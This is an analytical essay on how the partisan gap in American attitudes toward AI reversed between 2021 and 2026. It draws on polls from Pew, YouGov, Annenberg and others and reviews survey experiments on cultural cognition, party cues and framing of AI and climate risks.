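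## How the partisan gap over AI reversed between 2021 and 2026

In 2021, Republicans were more uneasy than Democrats about artificial intelligence. By September 2026, Democrats were more likely to call its risks very serious and to think it was developing too fast. The reversal took less than five years, which is too little time for either party's supporters to form new ideas about what makes a good society.

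Left and right have clearly changed places only on the fear that AI will end humanity. Polls mix up this fear with general unease about the technology, demand for regulation, and the priority people give AI when they vote. The parties were level on general unease when Pew Research Center last published a breakdown. Most people in both parties want more regulation, and few voters make AI a priority.

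### Five years of changing answers

Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives most of the party figures, and Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) puts the Republican lead in concern in 2021 at about 15 points. The table also includes three YouGov questions, one of them reported by ideology instead of party.

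| Date | Opinion | Republicans or conservatives | Democrats or liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | More concerned than excited (Pew) | about 45% | 31% |
| Summer 2023 | More concerned than excited (Pew) | 59% | 46% |
| June 2025 | More concerned than excited (Pew) | 50% | 51% |
| 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov, by ideology) | 45% | 42% |
| September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity (YouGov, by ideology) | 44% | 61% |
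| July 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 56% | 68% |
| September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | 29% | 53% |

Unease rose by about 15 points in both parties between 2021 and 2023. Among the whole public, the increase came in a single jump, from 38% in December 2022 to 52% the following summer (Pew Research Center, 2026). Those were the first months in which anyone could use ChatGPT. The national figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since, but the parties moved in opposite directions. From 2023 to 2025, the uneasy share of Republicans fell by 9 points and that of Democrats rose by 5, so Republicans accounted for about two-thirds of the change in the gap.

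Pew's 2021 question included a short description of AI programs, which Pew later dropped. That makes the change from 2021 to 2022 slightly uncertain, but it can't explain the gap between the parties in 2021, since everyone answered the same question that year.

Fear of extinction followed a different pattern. YouGov found that it rose by 19 points among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but barely changed among conservatives. If the samples were about the size of those in YouGov's 2025 extinction polls, around 1,100 people, the margin of error on the liberal increase would be about 10 points. The increase is therefore very probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 9 to 29 points.

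The widest gap in the table has no earlier figures to compare it with. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 45% of independents called AI's risks very serious, closer to the Democratic figure than to the Republican one. "Very serious" is the strongest answer available, and partisan gaps are often wider on strong answers than on mild ones. The 29% of Republicans who chose it does not include those who think the risks are "somewhat serious".

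Pew asked its question again in June 2026 and found 52% of the public more concerned than excited about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) breaks the answers down by age but not by party, so it is unclear whether Democrats have overtaken Republicans on this measure or the two remain level.

### Unease, extinction, regulation and priority

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) gives the best evidence that these opinions behave differently. It surveyed 1,330 randomly recruited American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Of these, 1,241 took part both times, so their answers can be compared to see whether individuals changed their minds. A gap between Democrats and Republicans has a margin of error of about 7 points.

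Democrats and Republicans differed little in their general unease about AI. In the summer, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next ten years, a difference that could be due to chance. Views differed much more by age and AI use. Among adults under 30, 47% expected a negative effect, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The figure was 54% among people who had not used AI in the past month and 29% among heavy users.

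Views on regulating AI differed more by party than by age, the reverse of the pattern for gloom about AI. In the summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The youngest and oldest adults differed much less, at 74% and 70%.

The 22-point gap on regulation is weak evidence of opposition to it, since only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans thought the government had done too much. Republicans were more likely to say it had done about the right amount (31% against 12%), but someone who likes the current administration might give that answer whatever they think about AI law. In the spring, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said "too little", and the small rise since then could be due to chance.

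Large majorities support specific rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. Support that high must include most Republicans. Because the question mentions slower development, the result is more convincing than simple approval of "guardrails", though respondents did not have to say how much delay they would accept. Given four options on the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

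Estimates of how many people fear extinction depend heavily on the question's wording. Quinnipiac found 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, about half of them very concerned. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. In The Argument's survey of voters a few months earlier, 27% thought extinction *likely*. These results are compatible, because people can be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival without thinking extinction likely. The later polls also followed public warnings from people in the AI industry.

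People who worry about AI do not all have the same danger in mind. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about AI agents harming it on their own. A voter in the larger group may want tough laws against criminals and foreign governments but care little about whether AI systems obey their makers.

Few voters name AI as a top issue, even among those who expect it to cause extinction. Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then change fast. Their evidence is that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Jain also compares AI with abortion, where polls had shown that ending the constitutional right would be unpopular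 but gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022.

The abortion comparison has a weakness, because voters knew which party to blame on abortion and many don't on AI. The automation result also comes from only two industries, which differ from the others in many ways besides exposure. But Annenberg's figures fit the idea that personal experience raises AI's priority. In the spring, 35% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours to AI. If the idea is right, AI may become a priority for Democratic voters first.

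### Goals that unite and divide the parties

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on keeping AI under human control, protecting American workers and promoting technological innovation, but differed on reducing environmental harm and competing with other countries. About eight in ten adults called human control a high priority, and as many said the same about protecting workers.

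Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too quickly, by 76% to 54% in AP-NORC's poll. YouGov's July poll had found a smaller gap, 68% to 56%. Different pollsters and methods could easily produce that difference, so the two polls don't show that the gap is growing. The national figure has hardly changed. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports 63% from a Pew survey in February, and YouGov found 63% and AP-NORC 64%.

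Agreement on human control is the most important result here for AI safety, but supporting it is also the easiest answer to give, since hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that machines should escape human control. AP-NORC asked people to rate the goals, not rank them, so the answers don't show what people would give up for human control if it conflicted with innovation, which both parties also favour.

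In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries (60% to 45%). Much as cultural theory would predict, individualists and hierarchs might see AI as a contest to win, and egalitarians might see it as a source of inequality.

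Annenberg asked what effect AI would have in thirteen areas of life, asking about some in the spring and others in the summer. For ten of these areas, the table gives the shares of respondents who expected a negative effect.

| Area | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| The economy | 45% | 30% | 15 |
| Household utility costs | 45% | 31% | 14 |
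| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 45% | 12 |
| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| Competition with China | 47% | 40% | 7 |
| Mental health | 52% | 46% | 6 |
| Medical research | 17% | 13% | 4 |

Democrats were more pessimistic in all thirteen areas, although several of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The parties are furthest apart on the environment, which divided them long before AI became a concern. Part of the new gap seems to come from the old one, as people who fear climate change find another reason to distrust an industry that uses a lot of electricity. Privacy and children's safety worry most people in both parties. A campaign that presents AI as an environmental problem would probably meet more Republican resistance than one about children's safety.

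Answers about "competition with China" are hard to interpret. Only 5% expected AI to have a positive effect, and 30% weren't sure. Some respondents may have meant that AI would help China overtake the United States, and others that it would make the rivalry more dangerous.

The parties also disagree about who should make the rules. 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead, while 15% of each preferred the states and most of the rest had no opinion. Anderson and Bishop report that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and a third trusted the EU. Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

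### Which party voters trust on AI

Four polls in September 2026 gave four different impressions of which party has the advantage on AI:

| Poll | What it found |
|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Small Republican edge |
| Rasmussen Reports | Significant Democratic advantage |
| AP-NORC | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |
| Quinnipiac | Independents side with Democrats |

*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) describes AI as the only bright spot for Republicans in the New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports published *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, which also found that nearly two-thirds of voters wanted the government to regulate AI. The Quinnipiac result is from Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), which also reported that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails.

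Much of the disagreement between polls probably comes from whether people can answer that neither party would do a good job. When AP-NORC offered that option, it was the most common answer, and the parties were two points apart. Without it, people with no real preference may choose the party they like in general or the one they associate with business and technology. Small differences in wording and sampling would then be enough to change which party leads. So neither party yet has the kind of established advantage on AI that Democrats have on climate change. President Trump doesn't have one either, since only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI.

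### Explaining the reversal

Trump's embrace of AI is the most obvious candidate. He has called for American dominance in the technology, and he returned to office between Pew's 2023 and 2025 surveys. The strongest evidence concerns trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, with answers from February 2026:

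| Not much or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Distrust of government went from being 16 points higher among Republicans to 13 points higher among Democrats. This is the same president-in-power effect seen with inflation, and changes in Democrats' views account for more than two-thirds of the shift. The reversal also helps explain the gap on regulation, since people who distrust the administration are likely to say it is doing too little.

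The effect explains unease less well. Democrats' unease rose by 20 points between 2021 and 2025, but 15 of those points came by the summer of 2023, under a Democratic president. Republicans' unease fell at about the right time, but Pew's published party figures don't show whether it fell before or after Trump's return. And conservatives are as afraid of extinction as they were in 2023, although a president they mostly support is enthusiastic about AI. If Trump changed opinion about extinction, he did it mainly by alarming liberals. That would resemble the out-group cue that Merkley and Stecula describe for climate change, with the parties reversed. This is a conjecture, because YouGov's two readings are three years apart and a lot happened in AI between them.

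Republican discontent may provide a second test. If Republicans are calm about AI because they are content with the government, they should worry more about AI as they become less content. The Harvard CAPS/Harris Poll (2026) found that the share of Republican voters who thought the country was on the right track fell from 71% in September 2025 to 56% in November 2026. The share of Republicans who told Annenberg that the government does too little rose by five points, which fits this explanation but is too small a change to be much evidence for it.

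A similar but smaller partisan gap opened over AI companies. The parties distrusted them equally in 2024, but by 2026 distrust was 12 points higher among Democrats. Worry about work may contribute. In an Axios-Harris poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages in the coming years. Egalitarians' suspicion of rich companies can't be the whole explanation, since they would have been just as suspicious in 2024. Perhaps Democrats came to associate AI companies with Trump as the companies' leaders grew closer to him. No poll described here tests that, and people may just as easily have turned against the companies because they had become more afraid of AI.

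Data centres are a poor explanation for the reversal, though they have become a major source of anger. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. The increase was 12 points for the whole sample and slightly more among the people Annenberg interviewed twice, so it reflects individuals changing their minds. But the gap between the parties narrowed slightly, and the increase came a year after Pew had found them equally uneasy about AI. People also evidently turned against local data centres without becoming more pessimistic about AI, since the share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell from 42% to 39% over the same few months, a change that could be chance.

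Changes among age groups have affected overall concern about AI more than the partisan gap. In 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, and by June 2026 it was 55%. Concern among older groups rose mainly before the summer of 2023. Because young adults lean Democratic, their growing concern must have raised the Democratic average, but the effect on the gap is small. Their concern has risen by 13 points since 2023. If people under 30 make up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, and nobody else had changed, this would have moved the gap by a tenth of that, or 1.3 points. Pew's gap moved by 14 points between 2023 and 2025 alone.

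The drop among people aged 50 to 64 may be more informative. Unease hardly changed among people over 65, but it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026 among those aged 50 to 64. Republicans do well in this age group, so the drop could reflect the same decline in unease among Republicans, but the published figures don't break down age groups by party.

Familiarity with AI can be ruled out more firmly as an explanation for the reversal. Heavy users are much less pessimistic than non-users, but the two parties use AI about equally. In Annenberg's summer survey, 34% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats had used it many times or almost every day in the past month. YouGov found in February 2026 that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI, though most people in both parties did not.

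Comparing Britain with the United States can help separate the effects of American politics from reactions to the technology itself. If people on the left everywhere grew more afraid as AI became more capable, Labour voters should have become more worried than Conservatives, as happened with liberals and conservatives in the United States. If Trump and his relations with American companies caused the change, British opinion should have shifted less. The British surveys from 2022 and 2024 described earlier found the right slightly more worried about AI, roughly as in the United States in 2023. But both came before Trump's return to office, and they asked different questions, so they can't show a trend. Repeating the 2022 question with British voters now would show whether the left there has become more worried too.

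## Experiments that vary the message, the messenger or the party cue

Polls can't show whether President Trump's enthusiasm for AI calmed Republicans, because much else changed in the same years. An experiment can separate causes that occur together. Researchers randomly assign people from one sample to read different messages, then ask everyone the same questions. If the sample is large enough, random assignment spreads age, party, temperament and existing beliefs evenly across the groups. The message is then the only systematic difference between them, so it must have caused any gap in their answers that is too large to be sampling error.

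Researchers can randomly assign the messages people read, but not the party they belong to. An experiment can therefore show that Republicans and Democrats react differently to the same message without showing that party loyalty is the reason. Much of the dispute over these experiments is about whether party loyalty explains the different reactions.

### Who counts as an expert

According to the theory of cultural cognition, people trust experts who seem to share their values. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, tested this on 1,500 American adults using three fictional professors. One was Robert Linden, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had a Harvard doctorate and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Everybody saw the same credentials, but some participants then read an extract in which Linden called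 human-caused warming beyond reasonable scientific dispute, while others read one in which he called that conclusion premature. The other two professors wrote about burying nuclear waste and about laws that let people carry concealed handguns.

Participants then said whether each man was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The table gives the estimated share who agreed, taken from *Cultural Cognition and Risk Communication*, a set of slides by Kahan, Braman and colleagues on their experiments.

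| Position the professor took | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is a high risk | 27% | 86% |
| Climate change is a low risk | 90% | 45% |
| Concealed handguns increase crime | 26% | 80% |
| Concealed handguns decrease crime | 89% | 45% |
| Buried nuclear waste is dangerous | 63% | 88% |
| Buried nuclear waste is safe | 80% | 60% |

Changing Linden's stated opinion shifted the share of people who considered him an expert by 63 points among hierarchical individualists and 41 points among egalitarian communitarians. Nuclear waste divided the two groups less than climate change or guns. People who discount experts they disagree with will misjudge what experts as a whole think, so each side can respect science and still believe that it supports them. In the same research, 72% of egalitarian communitarians said that most scientists agree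 humans are warming the planet, compared with 16% of hierarchical individualists.

A similar experiment, again with 1,500 people, varied the messenger instead of the position. It concerned the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. Without any arguments, 61% of hierarchical individualists and 66% of egalitarian communitarians thought the vaccine was safe for girls. After reading arguments for and against, the two groups were 14 points apart. The researchers then attributed those arguments to fictional experts with easily guessed values. When a hierarchical-looking expert attacked the vaccine and an egalitarian-looking one defended it, the gap grew to 24 points (47% against 71%). When the experts swapped sides, the gap nearly disappeared, with hierarchical individualists at 61% and egalitarian communitarians at 58%.

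### Bias, or different starting beliefs?

In the most famous experiment in this field, reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (first circulated in 2013), Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans an arithmetic problem based on a small table of results from an imaginary skin cream trial. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, because about three users got better for each one who got worse, compared with about five among non-users. Someone who looked only at the largest number, 223, might conclude that the cream works.

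Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns, with crime rates in place of rashes. The researchers swapped the column labels for a random half, so that the right answer favoured gun control in only one version. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream problem, as expected. On guns, they did well mainly when the right answer suited their politics. Partisans with low numeracy were about 25 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics than when it didn't, and partisans with high numeracy about 45 points more likely. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, checking the figures only when the obvious answer conflicts with their politics.

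Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). They published their analysis plan in advance so that they couldn't choose a flattering one afterwards, and their result was weaker than the original. The claim that numeracy worsens political bias also depends on comparing four groups (numerate and less numerate people, with answers that fit or contradict their politics), which requires very large samples. For both reasons, the claim should carry much less weight than its fame suggests.

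Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand make a more fundamental objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020). People with different politics usually also have different beliefs about the facts, and these designs randomise neither. Researchers therefore can't tell whether someone is judging evidence by what they already believe or protecting their place in a group.

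Judging evidence that way can be sensible. A hypothetical reader with no political loyalties is 90% sure that humans are warming the planet. She also thinks that 80% of professors are competent, that competent ones are right 90% of the time, and that the rest are right half the time. If a professor tells her that humans aren't responsible, the chance that he is competent falls from 80% to 59%. If he tells her that they are, it rises to 87%. A reader who starts out only 30% sure, but shares her other assumptions, would give the sceptical professor an 84% chance of being competent and the other professor 73%. The two readers disagree about which professor is more likely to be competent, though neither reader is biased. This could explain at least part of the change in Robert Linden's reputation.

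Kahan addressed the problem in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* (2016). In Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, a person multiplies their existing odds by the strength of the new evidence. Kahan argues that people must judge that strength independently of their existing odds. If they judge a study by whether they agree with it, no study can correct them. The critics can reply that this standard is too strict when people know little about a source and so have few other ways to judge it.

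Experiments that keep the evidence the same and change only what it seems to imply give Kahan's side a better answer. The groups that see different versions start with the same average beliefs, so those beliefs can't account for a difference between the groups.

Clear evidence should move opponents of climate policy towards the scientists' view if they merely start from different beliefs, but it could drive them further away if they are protecting an identity. Tests of consensus messages, which tell people that nearly all climate scientists agree, favour the first explanation. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), such messages greatly improved people's knowledge of what scientists think, but only slightly raised belief in climate change and worry about it. People on the right were among those who responded most.

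*A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial* (Stoetzer and Zimmermann, 2024) tested whether people deny human responsibility for climate change out of self-interest. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal accepted the study before anyone knew the results, and it had 4,000 American participants, all adults. Some divided money between climate charities, while others could keep it for themselves, which gave them a reason to tell themselves that humans weren't to blame. The chance to keep the money did not make people more likely to deny human responsibility. This counts against the idea that people doubt climate change to excuse their own behaviour, but it leaves open whether they doubt it to fit in with their friends.

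### The same evidence with a different remedy

Experiments on remedies keep the evidence the same and change the proposed solution. In an early one, Kahan's group gave 750 people a news story about a scientific report on the dangers of global warming. In one version, the scientists recommended pollution controls. In another, they recommended reviving nuclear power and repealing the regulations that held it back. Individualists and communitarians disagreed least about the risk of global warming after reading the nuclear version, when they were about 0.2 points apart on a six-point scale.

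Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, repeated the idea with about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Everyone read the same article about a study of carbon dioxide. It warned that the gas would linger longer than scientists had thought, and that even an immediate halt to emissions would leave risks for more than 1,000 years. Beforehand, each participant read one of three news stories:

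- In the anti-pollution story, scientists responded to the study by demanding stricter limits on emissions.
- In the geoengineering story, they called for investment in technology to alter the climate, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air or vessels that spray clouds to make them reflect more sunlight.
- In the control story, a town council required property developers to pay for traffic lights.

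Hierarchical individualists found the carbon dioxide study more convincing after the geoengineering story than after the anti-pollution story, by 0.17 standard deviations. Egalitarian communitarians found it less convincing, by 0.20, so the two groups moved towards each other. Both shifts are small and barely statistically significant. A shift of 0.17 would turn an evenly split group into one that divides about 57 to 43.

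The geoengineering story did not bring people closer together than the control story, which was about traffic lights. It divided them less than the anti-pollution story did, but that story pushed people clearly further apart than the control only in the United States. The results better support the conclusion that an unwelcome remedy can divide people than that a welcome one unites them. These differences concerned the quality of one study, and the stories did not significantly change the distance between the two groups on climate change itself. The researchers had expected this, since people already have firm opinions about the climate that a single article won't shift.

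The experiment also tested the common worry that people who hear of a technical fix such as geoengineering will stop caring about the problem. Those who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned than the control group, by 0.13 points on the researchers' scale.

This design largely answers the objection about prior beliefs, because people were randomly assigned a story. But the stories also gave them information. A hierarchical individualist who learns that scientists used a study to demand stricter limits may suspect them of being activists and so trust the study less. This might be a mistake, but it isn't the same as distrusting the study to protect one's identity.

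Campbell and Kay found much larger effects in much smaller samples in their solution aversion experiments. According to Duke University, participants in the climate experiment read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then read a proposed policy. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans said they believed the rise would be at least that large, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market and green technology. The proposed policy made no difference to Democrats. Campbell and Kay found a similar effect among supporters of gun control in an experiment on violent home break-ins, where the unwelcome solution was looser gun laws.

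The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants. If half were Republicans, randomly split evenly between the two policies, each percentage comes from between 30 and 47 people, and the margin of error on the 33-point difference is about 19 to 23 points. The effect is probably real, but it could be as small as 10 points, and large effects found in small studies are the most likely to shrink in replications. The researchers called for larger samples. The geoengineering experiment, with nearly 3,000 participants, is a better guide to the effect's likely size.

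*Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* describes two preregistered experiments on whether Americans prefer adapting to a warmer climate or cutting emissions. Their preference depended on their party and on whether the researchers framed adaptation as a response to climate change or to extreme weather.

### Giving a neutral danger a political meaning

Climate change had divided Americans for years before any of these experiments. In *Culturally antagonistic memes and the Zika virus* (2017), Kahan, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, Asheley Landrum and Kenneth Winneg tested whether they could divide people over a danger that had no political meaning. They used Zika, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe birth defects.

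A broad sample of American adults read one of several news stories about Zika. Those who read an ordinary public health story didn't divide along cultural lines. When the story linked the spread of the virus to global warming, egalitarian communitarians reacted with more alarm and hierarchical individualists with less. When it linked the virus to illegal immigration, the pattern reversed. The virus was equally dangerous in every story, but readers' reactions depended on whether the story associated it with a cause they supported or one they opposed.

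The researchers call such associations antagonistic memes. They argue that most dangers never acquire one, which is why Americans fight over climate change but not over the side effects of antibiotics. If so, the split over a new danger depends partly on accident, such as which argument an early advocate uses. The experiment measured people's feelings just after they read a single story, so it can't show that the division would last. It did show that either side can become the more frightened one, and nobody could have predicted which side from values alone.

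The same experiment could be run on AI, although the parties already disagree about AI's effect on the environment. A warning about AI that dwells on data centres' electricity use might divide people as the global warming story did with Zika, while one about Chinese AI might divide them the other way. Researchers don't appear to have tried this yet. It would be cheap, needing little more than three news stories about the same AI accident.

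### Cues from party leaders

A party cue experiment holds a policy constant and changes who supports it. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed university students a generous or a strict welfare scheme. Once they knew which one their party backed, the content of the scheme hardly mattered to them. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found a similar pattern for climate policy in an experiment on a national panel. Democrats and Republicans supported policies that came from their own party, although most Republicans in the researchers' 2014 and 2016 surveys believed in climate change. The researchers also interviewed four former members of Congress and concluded that politicians behave much like voters. On this evidence, persuading Republicans that the danger is real would not be enough to win their support for a policy Democrats had proposed.

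Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope's *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) is closer to the present situation with AI. They told some Americans that Donald Trump supported the liberal position on an issue and others that he supported the conservative one, which was possible because he had taken both positions at various times. Many Republicans followed him in either direction, especially those who knew little about politics.

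Opinion on AI policy should be unusually open to party cues. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of American state legislators, found broad support in both parties for AI policy in its early years, and attributes this partly to the absence of established partisan cues. The first clear signal may therefore have a large effect on people who haven't heard what their side thinks. Few experiments have yet attributed the same AI rule to Republican leaders for some people and to Democratic leaders for others. Until there are more, estimates of how much Trump could change Republican opinion on AI regulation have to rely on other issues, such as welfare reform, where voters lacked the personal experience they already have with AI.

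The largest recent experiment on AI and parties tested the reverse effect, how a position on AI affects support for a politician. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly warned against preemption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. Each participant learned that a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district might take one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centres. The candidate's party and position were assigned at random. Participants then said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

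Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Supporting preemption hurt Republican candidates among both Republican and Democratic voters in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, but did not hurt them elsewhere. Republican voters in strongly Democratic states favoured Republican candidates who supported it. Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral about the power plants, while Democratic voters opposed candidates who backed them.

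People are poor at predicting what would change their vote, and Toscano and Stone warn readers not to take the answers literally. Random assignment still makes the comparison between positions fair. The more detailed results are less certain. The 6,200 participants were split across two candidate parties, three positions, three groups of states and two groups of voters, which leaves an average of about 170 people in each combination and a margin of error of more than 10 points. The researchers drew extra participants from five Republican states, so the result for preemption there is among the better supported ones. It also suggests that Republican voters don't simply adopt Trump's view that state regulation should be limited, although the survey did not mention his view.

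### Extinction, jobs and children

Campaigners disagree about whether warnings that AI could cause human extinction distract people from the harm it does today. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a Zurich research programme on digitalisation. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of current problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or as a benefit. Those who read about extinction became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

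The sample is large enough to make the result good evidence about individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that the result doesn't settle whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Officials have a fixed budget, so they may have to choose between risks that a member of the public can worry about at the same time.

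A warning can raise concern without prompting action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tried to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 American adults 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling of each four. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Those about extinction did worst overall, and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

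The study has no control group and didn't measure anybody's views before and after, so it shows which messages people prefer, not which ones change minds or produce petitions. Because it only ranks messages against each other, the extinction messages could have come last and still been persuasive. Each theme had only three messages, so one odd message could skew the average. One about an AI therapist who made a user "doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the mental health theme's average. The participants came from online panels with quotas instead of a random sample. The paper also openly argues for mobilising the public.

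Even so, the result fits the polls in which many people who expect extinction don't name AI as a top issue. Extinction warnings appear to change what people believe about AI more easily than what they are willing to do. Trippenbach and colleagues see children's safety as a concern both parties share. People in their focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

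### Moral and religious appeals to conservatives

Another idea is to present a danger in terms of conservative values, such as patriotism, purity or respect for authority. Early experiments on the environment were encouraging. One of the best known, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (2016), reported that conservatives became greener when they read that protecting nature was a patriotic duty. Later attempts to reproduce such results have mostly disappointed:

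- FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that experiment, by Voit and colleagues in 2026. It failed. Across two studies, appeals to conservative values didn't narrow the divide between liberals and conservatives.
- FORRT also records a failed attempt to repeat an experiment in which conservatives responded better to comparisons with an unspoiled past than to warnings about the future.
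- *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists*, a plan for a new experiment, cites a 2025 registered report in which messages tailored to conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

The strongest evidence comes from a megastudy, a large experiment that compares many messages at once. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of the messages changed several attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. None made people donate more to environmental causes. The team had also repeated three highly cited strategies separately, with 3,216 people, and found limited evidence that they worked.

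The messages worked about equally well on both parties' supporters, including those that researchers had designed for one side. According to ScienceUpFirst, a Canadian campaign against misinformation, one of the two most successful messages combined the scientific consensus with a warning about fake debates, and the other appealed to the purity of American land. The appeal to purity worked without closing the gap between the parties, although it sounds like a message for conservatives. In Gallup's 2026 poll, Democrats and Republicans were 62 points apart on whether humans are the main cause of warming. A message that raised Republican agreement by 4 points and left Democrats unchanged would remove only about a fifteenth of that gap.

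Very few published experiments test religious appeals about AI. Toscano and Stone come closest, by asking voters whether they agreed with unattributed quotations from well-known people. Sixty percent agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that builders of AI must "cultivate moral discernment" in their work, and 44% agreed with a statement by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, that AI works "against the working man". On the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that developing AI is a moral obligation, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed.

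The difference shouldn't be credited to religion, because participants didn't know that a pope had written the sentence, and it asks for little that anyone would oppose. To measure the effect of a religious messenger, a researcher would have to show everyone the same sentence and tell a random half that it came from the Pope. The quotations do suggest that a wide audience accepts moral language about AI, including when it criticizes the industry.

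### How long the effects last

Most of the experiments described here measured opinions minutes after people had read something. Researchers who question participants again later usually find that much of the effect has gone. James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson's *Framing and Conversation* (2003) found that a newspaper article could shift people's opinions on campaign finance, but the shift had disappeared ten days later. It also disappeared among people who discussed the subject with others who had read a different version of the article.

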